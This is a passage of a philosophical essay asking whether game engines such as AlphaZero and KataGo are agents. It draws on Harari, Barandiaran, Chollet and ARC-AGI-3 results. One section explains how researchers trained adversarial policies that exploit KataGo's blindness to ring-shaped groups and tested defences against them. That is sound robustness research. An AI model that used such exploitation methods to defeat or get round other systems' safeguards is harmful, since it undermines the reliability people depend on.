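Here π is the agent, defined as a rule for choosing actions from what it has observed so far. E is the set of all environments that a computer program could generate and whose total reward is at most 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces μ, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum. Simpler environments therefore count for more, and this weighting also keeps the infinite sum finite.

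An example with invented figures shows how the measure scores a specialist. It has only three environments, and the generalist is mediocre or worse in all of them.

| Environment | K | Weight | Chess specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing a repeating pattern | 2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Finding the way out of a small maze | 3 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Chess | 5 | 0.03125 | 1 | 0.2 |

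The specialist scores 0.03125 × 1, or about 0.03. The generalist scores 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.125 × 0.4 + 0.03125 × 0.2, or about 0.18. It gets nearly six times the specialist's score, although it would lose almost every game of chess between them. If the three environments counted equally, the generalist would still score higher, but only by 1.1 to 1.0.

Legg and Hutter make the same point about Deep Blue, which gets a very low score because it gets no reward outside chess. The exact score is unknown, since no program can calculate K for every environment. K also depends on the programming language. In a language with a single short command for "chess", K might be 1 for chess, 3 for the pattern and 4 for the maze. The specialist would then score 0.5 and the generalist about 0.19. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that a poor choice of language can badly distort the measure. This is a reason to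 distrust precise rankings, but only a strange language would make a chess engine look general.

The formula takes an agent π as given and measures how well it does. A chess engine gets a low score as an agent, just as a very weak chess player gets a low rating but is still a player. So the measure supports the claim that engines are narrow, but not the further claim that they aren't agents.

### Changed rules

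An engine can also fail when its environment changes slightly. Canaan and colleagues summarize a paper by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who points out that AlphaZero can't handle variations of a game without further training. He also disputes DeepMind's claim that AlphaZero learned from a blank slate, and regards it as a hybrid of learned behaviour and human knowledge. Its programmers supplied the rules and the idea of looking ahead through a tree of moves, both of which people can learn.

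MuZero has since weakened the point about rules, because it learned its own model of what moves lead to. The point about variations also needs some qualification, because KataGo can handle many board sizes and sets of rules with a single network, according to its training site. It can do this because its developers chose those variations and included them in its training. A human Go player who hears a new rule can start adjusting immediately, though perhaps not very well.

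On most of the definitions discussed earlier, working only in a designed world is another limit on an engine's generality. But Kenton and colleagues' definition requires an agent to adapt when the consequences of its actions change, and a finished engine largely fails to do this. That is the best reason to think the objection counts against an engine's agency as well as its generality. It applies only to fixed engines, though, because one that kept training would adapt even in an equally small and artificial world.

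### Failures inside the legal game

Experiments with KataGo contradict the objection's assumption that an engine is at least reliable on its own board. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program, called an adversary, solely to beat one fixed version of KataGo.

The adversary's training resembled AlphaZero's, with two main changes. The adversary played against KataGo instead of itself, and learned only from its own moves. When its search reached one of KataGo's turns, it used KataGo's network to predict the reply, whereas an ordinary engine assumes its opponent evaluates positions as it does. The researchers began with early versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as the adversary improved. During games, the adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

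When KataGo played from its network alone, without search, the first adversary beat it in 99.9% of games by getting it to pass too early. KataGo lost because, under the computer scoring rules it was using, the adversary's scattered stones kept it from counting territory that a human player would have considered its own. These wins could be dismissed as a technicality. The researchers blocked the trick and trained another adversary, which found a more interesting weakness.

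In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The second adversary led KataGo to form a large ring-shaped group, then surrounded and captured it. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, and it often detected the danger only one move before the capture.

KataGo lost 97.3% of 1,000 games to the adversary when it used 4,096 search visits a move, a level at which the researchers estimate it is much stronger than the best human players. More search helped, but KataGo still lost 82% of 50 games with a million visits a move and 72% of another 50 with ten million, which would take more than an hour a move on a good home computer. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

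The adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but human amateurs beat the adversary.

People can exploit the same weakness. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the researchers, learned the attack by studying the adversary's games. According to *Human games*, a page on the project's website, he used it to win 14 of 15 games against a highly ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Wang and colleagues report that he won even after giving the bot a handicap of nine stones, an enormous advantage. He also won six of nine games against a different engine, Leela Zero. The attack is therefore a general strategy that works on more than one program, rather than a lucky sequence of moves.

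#### Attempts to fix the weakness

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from ring positions. The updated network learned to beat the original adversary. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested this defence and two others against newly trained adversaries. The second defence alternated between training an attacker and a defender for nine rounds. The third replaced KataGo's usual type of network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

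| Defence | New attack | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions (December 2023 network) | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Training on ring positions (May 2024 network) | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring around a very small group | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Long ring, many stones one move from capture | 512 | 81% |
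| Nine rounds of attack and defence | The same long ring | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring on a crowded board | 65,536 | 78% |

The gift attack is the only one in the table that does not use a ring. KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, as if it could capture one back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture. The network had trained under that rule, and one of its inputs marks the moves the rule forbids.

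The defences helped. The long ring nearly stopped working when the defender searched more, and training against any fixed attack took fairly little compute. But each defended program still lost to some new attack. The different rings look much alike to a person and are about equally easy to defend against, but the network seems to treat each as a partly new problem. It has apparently not learned that a ring of stones is a group like any other and dies when it runs out of adjacent empty points.

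Because the transformer had the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that plays only copies of itself faces opponents with the same weakness, so neither side is likely to create the positions that would expose it.

It is uncertain whether KataGo's current networks still have the weakness, because the newest network in these tests dates from May 2024. KataGo received a very strong new network in April 2026, and transformer networks the same year. Greater strength alone is a poor reason to expect immunity, since the earlier networks were already superhuman in ordinary play. Tseng and colleagues' experiment also gives little reason to expect that transformers will solve the problem.

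In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played KataGo in Seoul with a two-stone head start. He lost the first game and won the next two, according to 권 (2026), in *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다*. 천 (2026), in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*, reports that his win in the second game, by four and a half points after 290 moves, was the first by any professional against KataGo in an official game. Shin apparently won without the ring attack, so the match is better evidence of the distance between the best human and the engine in ordinary play than of this weakness.

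#### What the failures count against

These failures all happened on a standard board, under the rules KataGo was using. Its competence is therefore limited by the kinds of position that came up in training, which don't cover every legal game. The objection wrongly supposes that its limits are those of the designed world. Such gaps are probably not unique to Go. Canaan and colleagues mention a program for the video game Dota 2 that won 99.4% of its games against the public, although one team beat it ten times in a row.

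This makes engines look even narrower, and one could argue that it also shows KataGo was never trying to win, only repeating what had worked in self-play. An observer who assumed that KataGo would play well here would make the wrong prediction, as with the "flying dagger" opening.

But the goal of winning still explains much of what KataGo does in these games. It rates its position as winning and plays accordingly. When its search reaches the capture, the rating drops sharply. It also loses less often when it searches more. This looks like a system with a goal and a badly mistaken evaluation. A person who falls for a scam also acts on a mistaken evaluation, and we still consider that person an agent.

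After losing a ring of stones in this way, a person will probably watch for the same attack in the next game, while a fixed copy of KataGo can lose the same way any number of times. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that would update the program while its attackers are still learning. Such defences would reduce both the weakness and this difference between the program and a person.

### Electricity and the jungle

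The engine's dependence on electricity is the weakest part of the objection to its agency. If the power fails during a game, the engine stops choosing moves, but the moves it has already chosen are still its own. A patient on a ventilator depends on equipment that other people run, and still makes her own decisions. The people who control the supply do have power over the engine, since it cannot stop them from switching it off. An engine also does nothing to keep itself running, which matters if an agent must have needs or goals of its own.

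A chess engine in a jungle has no percepts and no available actions, like Franklin and Graesser's robot in the dark. But their definition makes agency relative to an environment, so an engine that can do nothing in a jungle can still be an agent in a chess game.

Engines have nevertheless had effects outside their games, including on how professionals train and which openings they play. These effects all depend on people deciding to consult an engine or copy its moves. Stockfish can't make anyone use its moves, so its power outside the game is small and indirect.

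The critics' prediction that such programs will never challenge people outside games is plausible for chess engines. It does not follow for AI in general, because an engine is confined largely by the inputs and outputs that people gave it. Another program might receive email and bank records, and be able to send messages and make payments.

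## Harari's reply that all intelligence depends on its environment

Harari answers that the same objection would count against people. In Sina's transcript, he compares a human left on Mars to a chess engine thrown into a jungle. He argues that human intelligence works only because trees, bacteria, insects and other organisms built a very particular ecosystem over four billion years. Fish did not create the sea they live in, nor monkeys their forests, nor mammals the oxygen-rich air they breathe.

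The reasoning behind these examples has three steps:

1. If being confined to an environment that others made ruled out agency, people would not be agents.
2. People are agents.
3. Therefore being confined to such an environment does not rule out agency.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to reject one of them. Few critics will want to reject the second, since they are contrasting engines with people. To reject the first, a critic has to name a kind of confinement that applies to engines but not to people.

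People can act in designed surroundings, as a rat does in a laboratory maze, so a chess engine isn't ruled out as an agent just because people designed the chessboard and not the sea. The crew of the International Space Station breathe air that machines supply and live in rooms that engineers designed, and nobody thinks this stops them from being agents.

Harari's reply can refute the objection without proving that engines are agents. Even if every agent depends on an environment, some things that depend on one aren't agents. A toaster depends on a power station and on bread of a certain thickness, so one could make the same reply about a toaster. Harari's argument that engines are agents is that they decide, learn and invent. If that argument fails, his reply gives no other reason to think they are agents.

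### Mars and the jungle

The comparison between Mars and the jungle conflates two kinds of dependence: what a system needs to exist or keep running, and the range of situations in which it is competent.

On Mars, the air pressure is less than 1% of Earth's, and a person without a spacesuit would pass out within seconds, which is dependence of the first kind. A jungle wouldn't disable a chess engine this way. Stockfish on a charged laptop would run there for hours and would find a strong move if someone set up a position, but it couldn't do anything else.

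We can separate the two kinds of dependence by supplying whatever is missing. A person on Mars with air, food and a suit could mend an antenna, look for ice or teach a colleague chess. An engine in a jungle with a generator could only play chess. The engine can do far less than the person, even though it needs less to keep running. On Mars, a computer on a rover could run it without air.

Oxygen is therefore an example of the first kind of dependence, as electricity is for the engine. The chessboard is mainly an example of the second. Most of Harari's examples are about staying alive, so they are a good reply to the complaint that engines depend on power stations, but a rather poor reply to the complaint that engines are narrow.

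The anthropologist Joseph Henrich discusses a better example of the second kind in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). The explorers Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of supplies at Cooper Creek, in the Australian interior, in 1861. They copied the local Yandruwandha people in eating a fern called nardoo, but apparently did not know how to prepare it safely. They wasted away while eating several pounds of it a day, and both died. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in. The explorers had enough oxygen and were as intelligent as the Yandruwandha, but they lacked knowledge that other people had built up over many generations.

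This supports what Harari needs to claim, that much of what looks like an individual's competence depends on a culture the individual did not make. But a person still differs from the engine, because a person can learn another culture's skills, such as how the Yandruwandha cook, and Stockfish cannot.

### Ticks and ants

Biologists have long held that each species deals with only a small part of its surroundings. The biologist Jakob von Uexküll used the word *Umwelt* for the part that an animal can perceive and act on. His best-known example, in *A Foray into the Worlds of Animals and Humans* (1934), is the tick. It waits on a twig until it detects butyric acid, which mammals give off through their skin, then lets go. If it lands on something hairy, it moves about until it finds bare, warm skin and starts to suck blood. The acid, the hair and the warmth are enough to guide the whole sequence,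 and everything else in the forest is irrelevant to the tick.

By this measure, a chess engine's world is not especially poor. A chess position contains far more information than the tick uses, and the engine has more possible responses. So if the engine's world contains too little for the engine to count as acting, the same is true of the tick. Some people will readily accept that neither acts, but they can no longer give the artificial board as their reason.

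Uexküll would not have regarded engines as subjects. He thought that an animal's own organs select what matters to it, and he opposed biologists who treated animals as machines. Engineers made that selection for AlphaZero, although a tick doesn't choose its sense organs either.

In *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969), Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer who had helped to write an early chess program, describes an ant making its way home across a beach. Its path is irregular because it keeps turning to get around pebbles and dips in the sand. Yet the ant may be following very simple rules, and the complexity of the path comes mostly from the beach. Simon suggests that people's behaviour also looks complicated largely because their environment is complicated.

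If Simon is right, we should give a chess engine less credit for the intricacy of its play, since much of it comes from chess. We should also give people less credit for the intricacy of their lives, which makes the comparison more even, as Harari wants. This doesn't count against the agency of either, because Simon's ant is still trying to get home even though the beach shapes its path.

### The no-free-lunch theorems

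Mathematics seems to offer a stronger version of Harari's claim. In *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997), David Wolpert and William Macready consider algorithms that search for a good value of an unknown function f. The function assigns one of a finite set of values to each of a finite set of points. An algorithm a examines m different points, and it may use the values it has already seen to pick the next point. It ends up with a list of values, d. For any two algorithms a₁ and a₂,

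Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂)

where each sum runs over all possible functions f. Any given list of values is therefore equally common whichever algorithm does the searching. If we score algorithms only by the values they find, they all have the same average score.

An example with three closed boxes shows why. Each box contains a 0 or a 1, so there are eight possible arrangements, and the task is to find a 1 by opening at most two boxes. Every strategy that doesn't open the same box twice succeeds in six of the eight. If the numbers never decrease from left to right, only 000, 001, 011 and 111 are possible. A strategy that starts with the right-hand box then succeeds in three of the four cases, while one that opens the left and middle boxes succeeds in two. The first strategy does better because it suits a pattern in the boxes, and it would lose its advantage in a world without that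 pattern.

No search method works well in every possible environment, so a method that works well must suit the environments where it is used. This makes precise the idea that competence depends on surroundings.

People who cite the theorem often forget its limits. It weights every possible function equally, and nearly all of these functions are patternless, unlike the world that people and engines deal with. It also ignores computing time and fails for some kinds of self-play. In *Coevolutionary Free Lunches* (2005), Wolpert and Macready showed that when a program picks a champion by having candidate players compete, some methods are better than others even on average over all possible games.

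The theorem's main limit in the dispute about engines is that averaging over all functions hides the difference between broad and narrow systems. A method that suits thousands of the problems that actually occur gets the same average as a method that suits only one, or as random guessing. The theorem rules out competence at everything, but it doesn't show how much broader human competence is than an engine's.

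François Chollet, a French AI researcher, made the comparison more useful in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks, relative to its built-in knowledge and experience. The less of either a system needs to handle something new, the more intelligent it is. On this definition, great skill at chess is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce it with built-in knowledge or tens of millions of training games.

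Chollet agrees with Harari that human intelligence has a limited range. One of his examples is the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a set of points. People who see the points on a page find routes close to the shortest. When asked for the longest route instead, they do worse than the crude rule of always going to the farthest point not yet visited. The two problems look almost the same, but only the first resembles anything our ancestors had to do.

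### Reason as a universal instrument

René Descartes thought that people differ from machines on this point. In the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), he accepted that a machine might do some things better than any person, as a clock tells the time better than we can. But he argued that a machine's parts need a particular arrangement for each action, whereas reason is a universal instrument that can serve in every kind of situation. He concluded that a machine could not, in practice, have enough different parts to act in all the circumstances of life the way reason lets us act.

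A modern critic could use this to repair the objection to engines by arguing that an engine, unlike a human, is competent in only one kind of environment. Harari's first premise would then no longer apply, because the critic would no longer be objecting that engines depend on an environment, as everyone does.

If the repair makes agency depend on something like universal reason, then the tick, the ant and the fish are not agents. Descartes accepted this and held that animals are automata. A critic who wants to count animals as agents has to require a breadth of ability that a fish has and a chess engine lacks, and then explain why agency starts there. Pointing out that a fish can do more things than Stockfish is not enough.

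The critic can also reply, from biology, that organisms make part of their environment. John Odling-Smee, Kevin Laland and Marcus Feldman collect the evidence in *Niche Construction* (2003). Beavers build dams, and the ponds behind them change which beavers survive. Earthworms alter their soil so much that later generations inherit soil better suited to worms. People have gone furthest, with farms, houses, heating, medicine and spacecraft. People in a spacecraft still need oxygen, but to build one, people had to work out what they needed and how to take it with them.

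In his reply, Harari stresses that people live in an environment they did not make, but his argument about bureaucracy later in the lecture requires that they have remade the planet over thousands of years. The two claims are compatible, because people made the laws and the cities but not the air. Together, however, they mean that his claim that all intelligence depends on an environment it did not make is only partly true.

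An engine in a match makes nothing of this sort. Its moves change the position on the board but not the rules. AlphaZero in training is a partial exception, because it learns from games against itself, and these get harder as it improves. Even then, it doesn't change the board or the definition of winning, which people set.

Like engines, newborn children and spiders that spin no webs haven't built anything, so making niche construction a requirement for agency would wrongly exclude them. Niche construction is still good evidence that people have far more control over their circumstances than engines have.

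### LeCun and Hassabis on general intelligence

Two AI researchers argued publicly in December 2025 about the breadth of human intelligence. Yann LeCun, who was about to leave his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. Fast Company (2025) quotes his explanation that people seem general to themselves only because they can imagine only the problems they can grasp, while many others never occur to them. One of his examples was chess. He said "We suck" at it because people don't have enough memory to explore the tree of moves.

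The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis granted that, under the no-free-lunch theorem, any finite system must specialise to some degree. But he called brains "extremely general", because in theory they could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. He also found it amazing that people invented chess, and that Magnus Carlsen can play it so well with a brain that evolved for hunting and gathering.

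Two months later, LeCun and three colleagues developed his side in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They answer that even if the brain is roughly a universal computer in theory, its limited time, memory and attention let it handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They ask whether Carlsen is "actually any good at chess" and conclude that, compared with computers, he is not. They also invoke the no free lunch theorem, which they restate as saying that finite energy spread over infinitely many tasks leaves nothing for each. That is a sensible point about limited resources, but it isn't what Wolpert and Macready proved.

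The example of Carlsen concerns how well people play chess, not how many things they can learn to do. Someone who learns the rules in an afternoon and never plays well can still learn plumbing, and losing to Stockfish doesn't reduce the range of things they can learn.

Hassabis's appeal to universal computers is also weak, because what a machine could compute in principle is little evidence of the range of tasks a particular system running on it can do. An ordinary laptop is approximately a universal computer too, yet Stockfish running on it cannot learn French. His remark about inventing chess is more relevant, because it concerns something people have done and engines haven't.

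The disagreement between Goldfeder and colleagues and Hassabis matters less for Harari's reply than it first appears to, because both sides could accept that human competence has limits, as Harari claims, and that it is much broader than a chess engine's. Goldfeder and colleagues grant that people have an "incredible ability to adapt and specialize" within the tasks they evolved for, and propose judging AI by how fast it learns new tasks. Hassabis admits some specialisation.

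### Play in unfamiliar games

Researchers now have a fairly direct way to measure this kind of breadth. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released a set of video games without instructions, so the player has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. As the foundation explains in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can use at most a few keys, an undo button and clicks on individual cells. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers avoided letters, numbers and familiar symbols so that players could not rely on knowledge of a particular culture.

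They also tried to stop one game from being a disguised copy of another. They treated two games as too similar if a single program could solve both and was less than half as long as the two separate solutions combined. No such test applies to a chess engine's training, because every game in it is chess.

People could solve all the games in the foundation's tests. The best AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026. That figure needs some explanation, because the score punishes wasted moves heavily. *Schema* (2026), a paper on programs that work out the rules of unknown environments, gives the formula. For a player who completes the first k of a game's L levels, the score is the smaller of

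(1 + 2 + … + k) / (1 + 2 + … + L)

and

Σ l · min(1.15, (h_l / a_l)²) / (1 + 2 + … + L)

where the sum runs over the completed levels, h_l is the number of actions in the human baseline for level l, and a_l is the number the player took. Take a game with six levels. A program that completes the first three with twice as many actions as the baseline scores 6 × 0.25 / 21, or about 7%. One that completes all six with ten times as many scores just 1%. A very low score can therefore mean that a program is helpless, or only that it is slow to catch on.

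The results changed quickly. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September 2026 on the standard set-up, where it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. With an adapter that preserved its reasoning between turns, it scored 99.9%. It needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports similar gaps for later models.

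| Model | Standard set-up | With the adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the best score on the standard set-up, 81.2%. ARC Prize lists much lower scores for other models from the same autumn, including 5.81% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 2.82% for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 0.42% for Meta's Muse Spark Open.

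Stockfish has no score because it accepts only chess positions as input and can't read a coloured grid. AlphaZero would need someone to write the rules of each game into its code. MuZero is closer to being able to play these games, but it trained separately on each Atari game and used 200 million frames or more. The foundation expects a person to finish one of its games in about 20 minutes.

Breadth therefore comes in degrees, from an engine for one game, to a network like KataGo's that handles many board sizes, to an algorithm that can learn many games through extensive training, to a model that works out an unfamiliar game while playing it. Unlike a finished chess engine, this last model changes its behaviour once it discovers what its actions do, even though its parameters stay fixed during the test, as AlphaZero's do in a match. Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would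 adapt its behaviour if its actions had different consequences, so on their definition this is a gain in agency as well as range.

But the games in ARC-AGI-3 are also small, closed worlds that people designed, with a handful of possible actions and a built-in condition for winning. A system that could play many of them would still be confined to designed environments, but not to a single one. Artificiality and narrowness are therefore different, though critics of chess engines tend to treat them as one fault.

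The tests also support Harari in a way he did not mention, because a model's range depends on the setup it runs in. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in one game where no leading model on the official table had got past the first level. When OpenAI let GPT-5.6 Sol keep its reasoning between turns and condense long histories, it solved all six levels without retraining.

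Performance also depends on how a world is presented to the player. *DiG-bench* (2026) imitated five of the ARC-AGI-3 games using short strings of text instead of coloured grids. People took a median of 23 steps and the model Gemini 3.1 Pro took 24, so the large human advantage in efficiency disappeared. Only five games were tested, and some of the spatial puzzles could not be converted exactly into text, but part of the earlier gap probably came from the visual format.

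These findings make it awkward to treat breadth as the whole of agency. If agency grew with the range of games a system can master, OpenAI would have made its model much more of an agent by changing two settings. One could reply that the settings created a different system with a better memory, and that memory matters to agency. But then the difference in agency would come from memory, and the number of games would be only a sign of it.

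### Bureaucracy as a niche

In the lecture, Harari builds on this reply to argue that people have spent thousands of years turning a planet without language into one full of documents, data and procedures. According to Sina, he thinks that people find this environment tiring and oppressive, whereas for AI it is like oxygen. No lawyer can remember every law, and no accountant every transaction at a bank, but an AI system could. He expects millions of AI bureaucrats to decide who gets a loan, who gets into university and who goes to prison. According to Video Highlight's summary, he compares people to the ancient microbes that filled the atmosphere with oxygen, which made life possible for some organisms but endangered many others. He fears that people may now be endangering themselves in the same way.

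Harari returned to the theme in a talk at the Milan Leadership Forum, published on 30 October 2026. Neely (2026), in *Bureaucracy is AI's habitat (Yuval Noah Harari)*, says he was arguing against the comforting thought that an AI in a jungle could never mine iron or build an army of robots. Harari answers that a banker who cannot use an axe can still clear a forest by writing documents and moving them through the financial system. An AI that can handle documents would not need to survive in the forest either.

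Harari's reply is a good answer to anyone who thinks AI is harmless because it is physically helpless, but it hardly applies to chess engines, since they can't function in an office any more than in a jungle.

Some institutions may soon need no human staff. In June 2026 Argentina's president, Javier Milei, announced a legal category for non-human companies. Harari (2026), in *Se l’intelligenza artificiale guida le aziende*, writes that such companies could own property, hire employees, sue people and donate to political campaigns, with AI making the decisions. They could have human shareholders but would not need them. In January he had warned that governments might one day grant AI legal personality, but he had not expected it to happen within months.

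All of this concerns power more than agency. A system's niche determines what its outputs can affect, whether or not the system decides anything. Neely, who advises companies on AI, argues against the talk's grander claims that once an organisation connects a system to decisions, money and permissions, the system has institutional power whatever anyone calls it. Britain's Post Office prosecuted hundreds of its branch managers on evidence from Horizon, an accounting program that showed losses that had never happened. Horizon ruined lives, though nobody would call it an agent. Harari's own best example, the algorithms that choose what people see on social media, is similar. He describes them as primitive and narrow but thinks they have changed the world.

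The comparison with oxygen is misleading in one respect, because people can change the rules of a bank or a court and require a human signature before a decision takes effect, whereas mammals could not choose to change the atmosphere. A system's power in a bank or a court depends largely on what the people in charge connect it to. If a bank approved a loan whenever Stockfish won its next game, Stockfish would have power over borrowers but would still choose its moves in the same way.

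## Whether an engine has goals of its own and can stop playing

In his reply to Dayk Jang in Morning Calm, Harari did not resolve the objection that AI does not set its own goals. He began with "Firstly", but the printed version has no second point.

He could have answered the point about goals by saying that an agent doesn't need to set its own. He seems to believe this, because in the same interview he describes media algorithms as concerned only with keeping users engaged, a goal that companies gave them. He could also have said that people didn't set their most basic goals either, since hunger and fear come from evolution. The first answer conflicts with several accounts of agency that are much stricter than the behavioural definitions.

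### Norms that a system generates itself

In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde start from the everyday idea that an agent is a system doing something by itself according to a goal or norm, and they turn this into three conditions.

The first condition is individuality: the system must mark itself off from its surroundings. An observer can treat a desk, a lamp and a computer as one "workplace", but nothing in these objects makes them a unit. In a living cell, chemical reactions build the membrane that keeps those reactions going. Barandiaran and colleagues argue that if an agent's boundary had to be drawn by an observer, the observer's own boundary would require another observer, and so on without end.

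The second condition is interactional asymmetry. The agent must be the active source of what happens between it and its environment. We can't test this by asking who supplies the energy, because a gliding bird uses the wind's energy and still steers. Measuring which side has more influence doesn't work well either, because someone diving off a cliff and someone falling off it move in almost the same way for most of the descent. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore require that the agent sometimes change the conditions of the interaction:

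dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p is part of Q

S is the state of the agent, E is the state of the environment, and Q is the set of conditions that shape how the two affect each other. The first two lines treat the agent and the environment alike. In the third, the agent's state changes some of the conditions, p, during a period T. For example, when the diver's leg muscles contract, they end her contact with the rock and put her into free fall.

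The third condition, normativity, is that the interaction can succeed or fail by a standard that the system itself generates. A bacterium that swims away from its food fails by such a standard, because it needs food to go on existing, whereas a planet cannot fail to obey the law of gravity.

| Case | Individual? | Active source? | Own norm? | Agent in this case? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
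| Cell with water passing through its membrane | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten whose mother is warming it | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

These judgments apply to particular interactions, so the person with the tremor is still an agent when she makes tea. Barandiaran and colleagues do not discuss game engines, but we can apply their conditions to AlphaZero.

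AlphaZero does badly on individuality. Each process in a cell would run down without the others, whereas AlphaZero's parameters stay in a file whether or not anyone runs the search. People decide whether "AlphaZero" means the file, one running copy or thousands of copies generating training games. Training comes closest to a self-sustaining loop, because the network and the search improve each other. But the loop doesn't depend on winning, since the program starts its next training game after a win or a loss and stops when the engineers' schedule ends.

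The case for the engine is stronger on asymmetry. A sacrifice that opens up the board changes what both players can do for many moves, and it comes from the engine's own search. The opponent also changes the position, but this doesn't rule out the engine's agency, because two agents can interact. This verdict is uncertain because, as Barandiaran and colleagues admit, the modeler often has to choose what counts as a condition of the interaction and what is an ordinary part of it.

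AlphaZero does not meet the normativity condition for agency set by Barandiaran and colleagues. They deny that a system is a model of agency if it only optimises a function fixed from outside, and a reward of +1 for winning is such a function. They also require an agent to benefit or suffer from its actions in a way that affects its continued activity. A bacterium dies if it keeps swimming the wrong way, but an engine is in the same condition after losing a hundred games in a row as it was before.

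Suppose a programmer runs an engine on a rented server and uses its prize money to pay the rent, so the engine will stop running if it keeps losing. It would be strange if this made it an agent, because it would choose every move exactly as before. Barandiaran and colleagues could reply that the engine's norm is still to win, and that nothing in the program responds to an unpaid bill. This reply is reasonable, but it means that having something to lose is not enough, and that an agent must also regulate its behaviour by what it needs.

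A human player's moves don't keep her alive either, so a purely biological version of this account would make it hard to count her play as agency. Barandiaran and colleagues avoid this problem by treating life as sufficient for agency but not necessary. Habits and social practices can also sustain one another. A professional's training, friendships and reputation may sustain one another in this way, and a run of losses threatens all three.

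Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, still bases agency on self-maintaining systems, which he traces from the simplest cells to human autonomy. In AlphaZero's training, a preference for an opening tends to last only if it keeps producing good results, which could be seen as similar to self-maintenance. But the training program would preserve losing habits just as well if someone reversed the sign of the reward.

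### Whether losing matters to an engine

In 1979, the philosopher John Haugeland made a related complaint about computers and language: "The trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn" (quoted in slides from the Topos Institute, 2025). According to course notes in Lancaster University's *The Prospects for AI*, Haugeland held that some stories make sense only to someone who can feel guilt, shame or embarrassment, and a computer has no sense of self for such experiences to diminish or enlarge. *Haugeland’s understanding* (2025) interprets "giving a damn" as care together with the capacity to take responsibility, and argues that nothing can understand without them.

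After losing his third game to AlphaGo, and with it the match, Lee Sedol apologised to the public. When AlphaGo lost the fourth game, its estimate of its chances of winning fell and it resigned. A low estimate affects which moves the program's search examines, but there is no reason to think that it is bad for the program.

However, a person can act without caring who wins. An aunt who is bored by chess may still play it with her nephew, and her moves are actions. Haugeland's defenders can answer that she cares about her nephew, and that someone who cared about nothing would have no reason to make a move. The complaint therefore counts against an engine's agency only if it is that nothing matters to the engine, in chess or anywhere else. Requiring that things matter to an agent in this way is also demanding for agency in general, since a bacterium has needs but no sense of self that a failure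 could diminish.

### Borrowed goals

In *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), Popa argues that a system may set itself smaller goals, but these serve a goal that people chose. Her main example is a program that monitors a user's mental health. It can recognise warning signs that nobody listed for it, and when it is unsure, it may overestimate the risk of self-harm. Popa argues that the workings of the software alone cannot explain this caution, because it makes sense only if the designers wanted users to seek help.

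AlphaZero learned by itself that a safe king is valuable, but only as a means to winning, the goal DeepMind had given it. DeepMind had little interest in winning chess games for their own sake and wanted to test a general method of learning.

Popa argues that AI systems have a minimal kind of agency, using the three conditions of Barandiaran and colleagues but adding that people supply the norms. The original third condition is stricter, because it requires the system to generate its norms itself. A system whose norms all come from people would therefore meet only Popa's version.

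People often pursue other people's goals. In Hungarian Philosophical Review's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the philosopher Fabio Tollon discusses what Deborah Johnson and Merel Noorman call "acting for" another person. A stockbroker sells shares because a client wants to sell, and a trading program can now do the same job. The stockbroker is still an agent, although the goal is the client's. She took the client on for reasons of her own, such as her fee, and she can turn the next one away. The program has no such reasons for carrying out the instruction. If that is the important difference, the trouble with an engine's goal is that the engine has no reasons of its own for pursuing it, not that people supplied it.

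### Goals from training and from evolution

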